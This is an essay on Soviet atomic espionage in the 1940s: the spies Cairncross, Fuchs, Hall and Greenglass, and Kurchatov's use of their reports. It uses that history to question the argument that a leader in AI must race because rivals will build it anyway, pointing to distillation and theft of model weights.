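# Nuclear espionage and how rival weapons programs drew on the leader's own work

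## The argument that a rival will build it anyway

Nuclear espionage is the secret passing of knowledge about nuclear weapons from one state's program to another's. In the best-known case, Soviet spies in the 1940s worked inside the Manhattan Project, the joint American, British and Canadian effort that built the first atomic bombs, and sent its results to Moscow. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first, a copy of an American design, in August 1949.

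That copy raises a problem for the common argument that it is better to build a dangerous technology first because a rival will build it anyway. In this race argument, the leader (the program that is ahead) can try to forecast when the rival will succeed but can't influence the date. But the Soviet Union ended the American monopoly partly by using American work.

Scientists who feared a German atomic bomb during the Second World War were the first to argue that a rival would build it anyway, though the German program failed. Today the argument mostly concerns artificial intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a narrative that has taken hold in the United States that the country is already racing China. It quotes President Trump ("WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!") and a 2024 recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic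 and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, applies the argument to companies: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He adds that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

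### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The rival will succeed in building the technology.
2. It will succeed soon.
3. Its success would be worse than the leader's.
4. If the leader builds the technology first, that prevents the harm or offsets it.

Critics of racing have drawn up similar lists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions behind the AI version of the argument: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, that national security depends on who that is, and that some other actor is racing or will race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, lists only two: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational actors who know this.

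The premises that the rival will succeed, and soon, assume that the date of its success does not depend on what the leader does. The assumption is explicit in *Claude's Constitution*, where Anthropic sets out the character it wants its AI models to have. The company calls its own work a bet that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier, and the bet depends entirely on that condition.

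The premise that building first prevents the harm also assumes, less visibly, that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's work. A leader who builds to stay ahead gains the full benefit only if building does not also help the rival advance. The comparison between the rival's success and the leader's rests mainly on a judgment about governments and their intentions, but copying can affect it too. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast interview *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* that developers who copy an American model's abilities often leave its safeguards behind. If so, the rival's version is worse partly because it was copied.

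Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also put the race argument in the form of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. If neither country races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. The numbers only rank the outcomes. Each country therefore does better by racing, with 4 against 3 if the other holds back and 2 against 0 if it does not, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the other side's choice is not fixed, because a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. The researcher Katja Grace had described the underlying worry in Time in 2023, that if a careful laboratory pauses, a more reckless one takes its place. She later objected, in *AI as a Trojan horse race* on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet,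 that this way of thinking presumes the other players to be "immovably committed to winning".

These objections concern what the rival wants, while espionage affects what it is able to do. A government determined to have a bomb may still take years longer to get one because it lacks a working design. In the game above, no payoff reflects the chance that one player, by racing, gives the other the means to race.

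American officials after 1945 made the same omission when they forecast how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The historian Michael Gordin collects their estimates in *How Long Until Armageddon?* They ranged from two years to twenty to never, and none explicitly allowed for spies inside the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project and knew the most about the spying, seems not to have considered it. Nearly all the forecasters guessed too late. Gordin attributes this less to espionage than to their failure to account for Stalin's power to force an impoverished economy into the work.

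In AI, some of those who make the race argument also describe a rival that depends on them. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that democracies must stay ahead of China's government in AI. It says Chinese models are close behind because of talent, loopholes in American controls on chip exports, and distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Tarun Chhabra, who heads national security policy at Anthropic, told the Freeman Spogli Institute that American developers were six to nine months ahead and might be about 18 months ahead without distillation. By his figures, distilling American models may account for nine to twelve months of Chinese developers' progress. Baker put the lead at about six months and thought Chinese developers would have very capable models in any case. Both were estimating, and both speak for companies that sell the models in question.

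Anthropic wants the United States to cut off the supply rather than stop building, with tighter export controls and action against distillation, and suggests that this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That reply is coherent, but it means the race argument holds only if the leader can keep what it builds and the contest is short. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, calls it an unfounded assumption that transformative AI is two years away and that only actions within that window will decide the outcome. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

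Amodei's position has shifted somewhat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for a slower pace but still held that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he repeated that authoritarian states must not be first, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, the leader is partly responsible for how soon its rivals build AI.

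### Replaceability and the counterfactual

The race argument often comes with a second claim, called replaceability, that the leader's contribution makes no difference because someone else would have made it. An engineer who joins a weapons laboratory may reason that another engineer would have taken the post, and a company may reason that a competitor would have made its product.

Replaceability is a claim about what would have happened without the act in question. Testing it requires removing from the history both the act and everything that followed from it, including its effects on the rival's record. The Soviet test of 1949 does not show that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1949 without the Manhattan Project, because the Soviet program had already absorbed American results. Similarly, a Chinese model that trails an American one by six months is poor evidence of where Chinese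 developers would be if the American one did not exist.

Without spies, the Soviet Union would still have known about Hiroshima, and its scientists could still have read what the Americans published. It would have lost those sources too if there had been no Manhattan Project, and Stalin would have had much less reason to hurry. Estimates of the time that espionage saved cover only the absence of spies, but someone deciding whether to build in the first place needs to know what would happen without the whole project. Chhabra used the word "counterfactual" about a different change when he asked where China would be if the United States had never controlled chip exports. He thought China might well be in the lead.

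### What a bomb program and an AI developer need

How much a rival gains from copying depends on which part of the work it copies. A bomb program needs fissile material (the uranium-235 or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction), a weapon design, and an industry large enough to make the material and the parts. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes two routes to the material. A program can mine and process uranium, then enrich it by raising the share of uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. It can also irradiate uranium in a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel.

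Fissile material is the major technical barrier to building an atomic bomb and takes most of the effort. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2001), most states can design an early type of atomic bomb, and some American college students have produced plausible designs from unclassified information. A reliable weapon still requires a technical team with special facilities and funding.

The Manhattan Project's accounts show the same thing. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists spending by site through 1945, not adjusted for inflation.

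| Site | Main task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | $390 million |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | $74 million |

The two production sites together cost about 21 times as much as Los Alamos and took some 84% of all spending. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the project pursued three enrichment technologies in parallel at Oak Ridge. Two of the plants cost around half a billion dollars each. A program has reason to pay for several processes when it does not know which will work, but a rival that knows can avoid that expense.

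The amount each part of a weapons program costs is only a rough guide to how long it takes. Plutonium is useless without a working design, so a cheap part of the program can still delay the rest. People who had worked on the bomb disagreed about which part was the real secret. The physicists, Gordin writes, thought it was the physics, which was not especially hard, while engineers such as Groves thought it was the industrial plant and the logistics. If Groves was right, a rival with a stolen blueprint still has most of the work to do. No country has built a bomb faster than the three and a half years the Americans took, including those that had an American example to follow.

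An AI developer needs research ideas, data and compute, the computing power that trains and runs the models. In training, the developer runs large amounts of text and other data through a network on many thousands of specialized chips, adjusting the network's internal numbers, called model weights, until its outputs improve. The weights are the finished product. Anthropic ranks compute first, ahead of talent, data and algorithms. Amodei calls the formula "incredibly simple", little more than the right combination of data and raw computation. This is one reason he thinks others would soon build whatever his company did not.

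Compute thus has roughly the same role in AI as fissile material has in a bomb program, as the expensive, physical part that a rival cannot get from a document. But a finished model is easier to steal than plutonium, which is guarded and yields a thief only the amount taken. Model weights are a file, so someone who copies them has the result of the whole training run, and the owner may not notice. "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen," Chhabra said of distillation. A thief with the weights needs less compute because the training is already done, though running a model for millions of users still takes a great deal.

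### How a rival draws on a leader

A leader's success shows rivals, at the least, that the technology is possible. Before August 1945, a government considering a bomb had to allow for the chance that none could be built. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki removed that doubt, and the United States could have prevented this only by never testing or using the weapon. Releasing a new AI model similarly shows rivals immediately that such a model can be built.

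A rival can also learn which routes work, which shortens its search even without technical details. Knowing what the leader tried and abandoned is nearly as useful as knowing what succeeded. Some of this information is public. The American government released an official technical history of the Manhattan Project days after the bombing of Hiroshima. AI developers publish research papers, and some publish the weights of their models. Amodei's own strategy relies on this kind of borrowing, since he hopes for a "race to the top" in which other companies adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Rivals who watch a leader closely enough to copy its safety methods will presumably copy other things too.

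Designs are a more concrete gain and are usually secret. In a weapons program they include drawings of the bomb and plans of the plants that make its material. The nearest equivalents in AI are source code, training methods and model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no AI company can yet keep a well-resourced state from stealing its weights, so a competitor may always be able to catch up if it has the skill to use and improve what it takes. A rival can get a similar result more slowly, and without a break-in, through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives to users.

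The remaining gains are people, equipment and materials. Someone who has done the work has tacit knowledge, the skill that documents do not fully convey, and takes it to a new employer or country. Equipment and materials matter most when industrial capacity limits a program. Colin Kahl, who interviewed Baker and Chhabra, mentioned smuggled Nvidia chips in illicit data centers and reports that Chinese developers had trained AI models on rented computers in places such as Malaysia.

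The leader can also slow a rival by controlling materials. An organization under Groves had cornered 97% of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and according to Gordin this significantly hampered the Soviet project. Export controls on chips have the same purpose. A dependent rival, one whose arrival date depends partly on what the leader does, may therefore arrive either later or sooner than it would have alone. Rivals can also get help from sources other than the leader. The Soviet project used German specialists and heavy industry that Stalin took from Central and Eastern Europe.

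## British reports and the start of the Soviet project, 1941–1945

Before any spy reports arrived, Soviet physicists had worked out for themselves that uranium might make an explosive. The Soviet Union set up a small uranium project in September 1942, after learning that Britain, the United States and Germany were working on a bomb, and turned it into a crash program only after Hiroshima.

### Soviet research before the German invasion

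German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in 1938. Physicists in Leningrad, many from an institute founded by Abram Ioffe, soon began studying it. Between 1939 and 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton calculated the conditions for a chain reaction, in which one splitting nucleus sets off others. The historian David Holloway describes their work in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). They concluded in a paper still unpublished when the war intervened that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, had reached the same conclusion in a secret memorandum of 1940. Both pairs built on an article that Peierls had published openly after wondering whether he should.

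In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. That July the Soviet Academy of Sciences formed a Uranium Commission to coordinate research, including work on enrichment. Some physicists already had weapons in mind. In February 1941 one of them, V.A. Maslov, wrote to the defense commissar, Marshal Timoshenko, about the need to organize work on atomic energy for military purposes (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941).

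Opinions differ on how strong Soviet nuclear physics was. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, the RAND Corporation found that it was as advanced as any other country's in 1939 and 1940. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), who work at the institute that grew out of the Soviet bomb laboratory, say much the same in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*. They quote Petrzhak's belief that without the war Soviet physicists might have achieved a chain reaction before 1942. A 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books calls the field "not very strong" and held back by slow news of Western discoveries. Petrzhak's date looks optimistic, because the kind of reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 needed far more uranium than Soviet laboratories could obtain. But at least in theoretical work, the Soviet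 physicists were not far behind the British.

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Soviet nuclear research largely stopped. Some physicists joined the army and others took up war work. Igor Kurchatov, who had led nuclear research at Ioffe's institute, spent that autumn protecting Black Sea ships against magnetic mines.

### The MAUD report and who passed it on

The Frisch-Peierls memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, a group of six physicists, to check its argument. In July 1941 they reported that a bomb was feasible and that Britain could have one within a few years. Churchill decided to go ahead. The British shared the report with American scientists, and Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, briefed President Roosevelt on it in October. The report also reached Moscow that month, without British permission, through the Soviet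 embassy in London. Britain was the leader at this point, and both the Americans and the Soviets were learning from its work.

Holloway names the source of the 1941 leak as John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, who chaired the British cabinet's scientific advisory committee. A KGB footnote to Soviet documents published in Moscow instead names the diplomat Donald Maclean, under the cover name "Leaf". The writers Jerrold and Leona Schecter cited that footnote in a 1994 exchange in The New York Review of Books, which also printed a signed denial by Cairncross. He said his name had appeared on the committee's minutes through a clerical error and that Maclean had access to its papers in 1942, though access in that year would not explain a leak in 1941.

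A decoded Soviet telegram in the Wilson Center's collection *Venona London KGB* shows that "Leaf" was supplying material from London by 1 September 1941. The codebreakers noted that the telegram opened like later ones carrying documents stolen by Maclean, but they inferred only that "Leaf" was also an active and successful agent. Vassiliev's *Yellow Notebook No.1* (2007), which contains notes from KGB files, however, describes Moscow using an agent called "Liszt" in late 1941 to find out why American scientists had come to London about uranium-235. Vassiliev identifies "Liszt" as Cairncross.

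The two cover names may well be the same name. The Russian word *list* means "leaf", and Russians spell the composer Liszt's name the same way, so a translator or KGB editor could easily have mistaken one agent for two. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that KGB files opened in the 1990s identify Cairncross as the agent who supplied secret papers on the British atomic project. The evidence favors Cairncross, though the KGB's footnote still counts against that identification. Neither man worked on the bomb, so either would have been passing on an official's copy of a scientific report.

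At first the Soviet government did nothing with the British reports. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that might be ready in three years could not stop them. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also thought the material from the Cambridge-educated spies in London, including Cairncross, seemed too good to be true. According to Cook in *Radioactive Leak*, Beria believed the reports were probably a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into costly and useless research.

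A scholarly review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, objects that Beria started and directed the atomic espionage himself, and that he first drew Stalin's attention to the Allied plans in early 1942. Vassiliev's notes support part of this, showing that in April 1942 Moscow sent its New York officers seven questions about uranium, ranging from American methods of separating uranium-235 to the state of German work. Beria could have collected reports that he did not yet trust. His doubts affected how the government used the information more than how hard his service tried to get it.

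### Flerov's letter and the decision of September 1942

Flerov, then serving as a lieutenant, reached the same conclusion as the spies without secret information. He looked through American physics journals and found no new papers on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a weapon, though he could not learn from the missing papers how they were doing it. After failing to persuade his colleagues and government officials to restart fission research, he wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

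It is unclear how much the letter mattered. By then Stalin's government also had the MAUD report and, from other sources, information about a German project. It consulted several scientists without telling them about the intelligence. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive, drafted by Ioffe, which ordered the Academy to resume uranium research and to report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. The first Soviet decision was therefore a response partly to the Allies and partly to Germany, which was then the more pressing danger. It committed the country to very little. A February 1943 progress report, the Wilson Center's *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943), shows that scientists had only a draft design for an enrichment installation that was due to be built by 1 January.

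Ioffe declined to lead the project because of his age. The famous physicist Pyotr Kapitsa told Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov that the atomic bomb was not a weapon for this war. Molotov, who oversaw the work, chose Kurchatov, who was then little known, and showed him the intelligence in the autumn of 1942. Kurchatov sent Molotov an analysis on 27 November and asked for a larger effort. The next day, according to Vassiliev's notes, Moscow told its London officers to find more material on uranium immediately because the leadership meant to reach "a decision of national importance". An order of 11 February 1943 made Kurchatov scientific leader, and in April the Academy founded his Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow.

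### What Kurchatov learned from the reports

Kurchatov assessed the intelligence in two handwritten memoranda to Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy premier, in March 1943. Khariton, who later led the design of the Soviet bomb, and Yuri Smirnov published extracts from them. In the extracts, Kurchatov compares the foreign results with Soviet ones point by point.

Much of Kurchatov's memorandum of 7 March concerns results that confirmed Soviet work. He thought it very important that Frisch had confirmed the spontaneous fission that Flerov and Petrzhak discovered. Spontaneous fission limits how a uranium bomb can be set off. Kurchatov wrote that the method for doing so in the British material was "not at all new to Soviet physicists", since Flerov had proposed something similar and done calculations for it. Measurements from Kurchatov's own laboratory also agreed with published French and American figures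 for the number of neutrons that each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. Such results did not spare the Soviet physicists any inventive work, but they showed a small group with little equipment that it could rely on its own work.

Some conclusions, even on important points, seemed to him dubious or poorly supported. He was surprised that Western physicists preferred to enrich uranium by diffusion, which passes it as a gas through porous barriers, rather than in centrifuges, which spin it. By July he was asking for the design of a diffusion machine, but his laboratory had not dropped the centrifuge method. According to Scientific Russia's *Nuclear research origins*, the laboratory's tasks for 1943 included producing a minute sample of uranium-235 with a centrifuge.

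The largest change of direction came in the memorandum of 22 March. The intelligence contained what Kurchatov called "fragmentary remarks" suggesting that a reactor's products might replace uranium-235 as the material for a bomb. He went back to articles on elements heavier than uranium that the American journal *Physical Review* had printed almost three years earlier, in the summer of 1940. From those articles and existing theory, he worked out for himself that one such element, now called plutonium, should sustain an explosive chain reaction, and that chemists could extract it from a reactor. He saw "a new trend in the solution of the entire uranium problem".

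Kurchatov wrote that using plutonium would remove the need to separate the isotopes of uranium, the forms of the element that differ in weight. This was a valuable suggestion, given how much the Americans would spend on enrichment, although the Soviet program eventually pursued both plutonium and enriched uranium. Later in 1943, according to the *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, he told Pervukhin that 237 intelligence documents on producing the two materials were of great value. The same book quotes Khariton's later judgment that intelligence had saved time and helped to avoid failures.

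His knowledge had large gaps. Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942, but three months later the Soviet scientists closest to the intelligence still thought Fermi was in New York and did not know what type of reactor the Americans intended to build. The writer Thomas Powers pointed this out in the 1994 exchange, and dated the first intelligence material from the United States to the middle of 1943 at the earliest. Some American results reached the Soviets through Britain. Bertel Broda, who worked in a British government laboratory in Cambridge, could read the bulletins that the Americans sent to Britain, and he agreed in January 1943 to report to Soviet intelligence. According to Vassiliev's notes, he was the main source on both countries' work in August 1943. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British project, had also begun reporting before he left for America.

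### A small project until Hiroshima

Kurchatov began with two lathes, 30,000 rubles, ten apartments, a gram of radium and a small stock of uranium. In 1944 his laboratory had about 100 people, including support staff. Recruiting was slow because every institution had other wartime priorities. By spring he reported that the theoretical work was complete and that practical work now required uranium, which Soviet mines were not yet supplying in quantity.

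On 29 September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria that he had spent a month studying 3,000 pages of new material from abroad, which described an unprecedented concentration of scientific and engineering effort. He wrote that the situation at home remained "completely unsatisfactory", especially in raw materials and enrichment. He blamed a lack of unified leadership and said that the organizations involved underestimated the problem. By then the program was receiving more secrets than it could use, and more intelligence would not have relieved its shortage of uranium.

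In December 1944 responsibility passed from Molotov to Beria, and the work sped up. Even so, Holloway estimates that no more than about 1,000 people were working on the project in early 1945, roughly as many as on the German one. In May, Beria and Kurchatov, who had better access to the Allied work than anyone else in the Soviet Union, asked for 400 more people for the laboratory but did not yet propose building a new industry.

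At the Potsdam Conference in July, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Stalin showed little interest, but according to the Nuclear Museum he privately told his advisers to speed up Kurchatov's work. According to the 1995 review, it is less certain that he understood what Truman meant. He clearly understood the significance of Hiroshima, and on 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, the State Defense Committee created a Special Committee of nine people to run all uranium work. A new body under it, the First Chief Directorate, was to build and manage the industry, including mines, reactors and enrichment plants. Kurchatov received almost unlimited powers to organize the scientific work.

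The project grew in scale as well as changing its organization. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov not to waste time on small-scale work and to proceed "on a Russian scale", according to Kurchatov's notes of the meeting, the Wilson Center's *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov, lead scientist for the Soviet* (1946). The country had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, but internal documents called the bomb "Problem Number One". In August 1945 the government did not know where it would get the uranium it needed. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the program, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

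### Whether the crash program needed the Allied one

Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have proceeded without intelligence, though more slowly. Zhang (2023), in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, similarly concludes that the Soviet Union could have completed the research alone with more time and resources. The quality of the physicists' work before 1941 makes both judgments of their ability plausible, but neither shows that Stalin would have paid for the factories. Kurchatov had appealed for support since 1942, backed by foreign reports, but Stalin committed the country to a crash program only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

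Even without spies, Stalin would probably have ordered a crash program after Hiroshima, but it would have started from a project that was less prepared or barely existed. There would probably have been no crash program in 1945 if the Allies had not built the bomb.

It is harder to say whether the Soviet Union would have built a bomb some years later if there had been no Allied project. Zeldovich, Khariton and Flerov would still have known that a bomb might be possible, and the reports of German work might have been enough to start a small project in 1942. But Germany's defeat would then have removed one reason to continue, just as the country needed its engineers and materials for rebuilding. The answer also depends on how much of the Allied effort is assumed away, because Britain had decided to build a bomb in 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed, and a British bomb might have alarmed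 Stalin as much as an American one. The surviving documents record how he responded to a weapon that had already been used, so they cannot establish how much he would have spent on developing one if no other country had built it.

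## What the spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on

By September 1944, when Kurchatov was reading through the latest foreign material, Soviet intelligence had sources inside the Manhattan Project. *Spies* (2009), by John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, estimates that these sources sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material in all. Very few people supplied it. About 200,000 people took part in the wartime work in America, Britain and Canada, and only a few hundred knew enough to give a rival important data, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff report of the U.S. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The eight spies in the table were one in 25,000 of the participants.

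| Spy | Post | Period of spying | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | British physicist in Birmingham, New York, Los Alamos and Harwell | Early 1940s to 1949 | Decoded cables, confession |
| Theodore Hall | American physicist at Los Alamos | From October 1944 | Decoded cables, KGB files |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Late 1944 to about 1946 | Decoded cables, confession |
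| Russell McNutt | Engineer in New York, designing an Oak Ridge plant | From 1944 | KGB files |
| Clarence Hiskey | Chemist in New York and Chicago | By 1943 | FBI surveillance |
| Allan Nunn May | British physicist in Montreal | 1945 | Soviet embassy papers, confession |
| George Koval | Army technician at Oak Ridge and in Ohio | Until 1946 | Fragmentary accounts of the GRU |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | By 1945 | FBI recordings, KGB files |

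The decoded cables come from Venona, an American project that broke the codes on Soviet intelligence messages of the 1940s. The U.S. government kept the results secret until 1995. Most of what historians know concerns the Soviet civilian intelligence service, usually called the KGB, though it had other names at the time. They know far less about the GRU, or Soviet military intelligence, as Haynes explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview*. No one has identified the people behind some of the cover names in the cables, so the list of known spies is probably incomplete.

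### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union more of value than anyone else. He had been a Communist student in Germany, fled the Nazis in 1933 and settled in Britain. Peierls asked for his help in Birmingham. In 1941 Fuchs received clearance to work on the British bomb project, according to the British government historians' *What’s the Context?* (2020). In his 1950 confession, extracted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he recalls that at first he meant only to tell the Soviet authorities that work on a bomb was going on. The National Archives' catalogue dates his offer to 1942. He soon passed on much more. A GRU report of January 1944, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, lists theoretical calculations on fission and on a uranium bomb among the things he had passed in Britain, and adds that Moscow thought highly of them.

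In December 1943 Fuchs moved to New York with the British mission to work on gaseous diffusion, the enrichment method that Western physicists, to Kurchatov's surprise, preferred. He was one of three British scientists with complete access to the diffusion research at Columbia University. Alan Carr's *Oscar Seborer* (2020) reports that Fuchs also advised Kellex, the company designing the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and by his own account developed the theory of the plant's control system.

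The congressional staff thought that Fuchs's reports from New York on gaseous diffusion spared the Soviet Union much of the cost of exploring other enrichment processes, since diffusion became almost the only method the Americans used after the war. That probably gives the reports too much credit. In 1944 the Americans did not know which of their three processes would be best, so Fuchs could describe one in detail but could not tell Moscow that the other two would prove unnecessary.

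The GRU, which had handled Fuchs in Britain, transferred him to the KGB. His new contact was Harry Gold, an American chemist who already carried industrial secrets for the Soviets. To recognize each other at their first meeting, in February 1944, Fuchs was to hold a book and a tennis ball and Gold was to carry a third glove. KGB officers thought the arrangement ridiculous, but it worked. The KGB lost track of Fuchs for months when he left for Los Alamos that August (the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission later gave the date as December). Gold found him again when Fuchs visited his sister, and then made several trips to New Mexico to collect his papers.

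At Los Alamos, Fuchs worked in the Theoretical Division under Hans Bethe, who later said that Fuchs "knew everything we did". The laboratory gave scientists much broader access than technicians, and Fuchs attended meetings that brought its divisions together. He worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by compressing its core with explosives. According to Carr, he was one of very few people who thoroughly understood the physics, and almost the only senior researcher who also knew how a plant enriched uranium. He gave Gold extensive quantitative data in writing, as well as early American ideas about a hydrogen bomb. He knew less about making plutonium, so Moscow had to rely on other sources or its own research for reactors.

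Fuchs returned to Britain in mid-1946 to head theoretical physics at Harwell, the main British atomic laboratory, and kept reporting from there until 1949. In November 1947 he visited the United States for a conference on which wartime secrets the three allies could release. The Atomic Energy Commission approved the visit, and the FBI later found no record that the commission had asked it to check his name.

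Fuchs's confession establishes that he spied, and the decoded cables agree with it. Khariton later wrote that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to him. Exactly what Fuchs passed on is less certain. Haynes thinks he played down what he had passed from Harwell, perhaps because he feared a harsher sentence. In 1951, American officials considered the opposite possibility, that Fuchs had confessed to betraying secrets he had in fact kept, hoping the government would publish them and Moscow could read them in the newspapers. Partly for that reason, they kept most of the confession secret.

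### Theodore Hall and the value of a second source

Theodore Hall came to Los Alamos from Harvard in January 1944, aged 18, and worked on implosion as a junior physicist. He feared an American monopoly on the bomb. That October he took leave to celebrate his birthday in New York, where he and his former roommate Saville Sax looked for a Soviet agent. Each found one, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*.

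Hall handed over a report on Los Alamos that named its leading scientists and what each worked on. The KGB's New York officers described the report in a cable of 12 November 1944 that used Hall's real name instead of a cover name, which makes the identification unusually secure. Later deliveries covered implosion and methods of enriching uranium. Sax carried the first of these later deliveries, and Lona Cohen, another Soviet agent, subsequently took over as a courier.

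In the early 1990s, retired KGB officers published memoirs describing a Los Alamos spy called "Perseus", whose history did not match Hall's. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, conclude that the Russians invented Perseus to protect Hall, who was still alive. After the release of the cables, Hall came close to admitting what he had done.

Hall's information was more useful because it overlapped with what Fuchs supplied. A single source might exaggerate what he knows, and a double agent might deliver false designs. Beria had suspected that the early reports from London were deliberately false. Neither man knew the other was a spy, and they used different couriers, so if both described the same design, the simplest explanation was that Los Alamos was building it. Both could still have learned the same mistake from their colleagues, but the test of July 1945 and the bombing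 of Nagasaki showed that the design worked.

The overlap also makes it harder to say how much any one spy mattered. Fuchs alone would probably still have given Moscow the main features of the design, but Moscow would have had less reason to trust them. Hall's more limited account would have been far more important without Fuchs. In *Why spy?*, Alex Wellerstein (2015) judges that the spies together gave Moscow a reasonably complete understanding of how implosion was supposed to work.

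### Greenglass and the Rosenberg network

David Greenglass, the third source on implosion, was an Army machinist without scientific training. Julius Rosenberg, the husband of Greenglass's sister Ethel, was an electrical engineer who recruited engineers and scientists for the KGB. When Rosenberg learned that Greenglass was working on a secret project in New Mexico, he realized from KGB briefings that it must be the atomic bomb project. Army security already knew Rosenberg was a Communist, so Greenglass's wife Ruth went to New Mexico and asked her husband to spy. He agreed.

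Greenglass made parts for shaping the explosives in the implosion bomb. He gave Gold sketches and descriptions of this work, with lists of scientists and possible recruits, and later supplied a diagram of the whole bomb with a written explanation. He also provided a physical sample of part of the triggering mechanism. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought the diagram counted for little beside what Fuchs had sent, though it looked like the secret of the bomb at the Rosenbergs' trial. A Soviet official asked Greenglass for a formula about the explosives, but he could not supply it. When Gold later offered to visit him again, Gold's superior said it was not worth the trouble. Greenglass was mainly useful for confirming parts of what the physicists reported, and he added some workshop detail they may have lacked.

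Rosenberg's other atomic source was Russell McNutt, a civil engineer and fellow Communist. McNutt got a job with Kellex at Rosenberg's urging and joined the team designing the diffusion plant. He could report on buildings and equipment, while Fuchs supplied theory. The KGB and his employer both wanted him to move to Oak Ridge, but he had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York and preferred to stay near it.

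Members and contacts of Rosenberg's network worked on radar, other electronics and aircraft, and most of what the network delivered had nothing to do with atomic bombs. Alfred Sarant, an engineer at Western Electric and later Bell Laboratories, eventually fled to the Soviet Union, as did another engineer, Joel Barr. Prosecutors accused Morton Sobell of passing radar and electronics data. William Perl, an expert on aerodynamics, went to prison for perjury.

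The evidence varies from person to person. In August 1950 Meredith Gardner, the leading Venona codebreaker, summarized the network in a memo for the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA 1950). He cited a cable about Max Elitcher's access to valuable artillery material, but noted that no message showed whether Elitcher had supplied any. In 1951 the congressional staff found that the Rosenbergs' spying involved atomic energy only through Greenglass. The staff did not mention McNutt, but even counting him, atomic espionage was a sideline for the network.

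### Nunn May, Koval and Seborer

Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass are famous for their reports on Los Alamos. Soviet intelligence learned less about the production of fissile material, the far costlier part of the project. Wellerstein writes that the Soviets had some stolen information on production but had to work out most of the details themselves.

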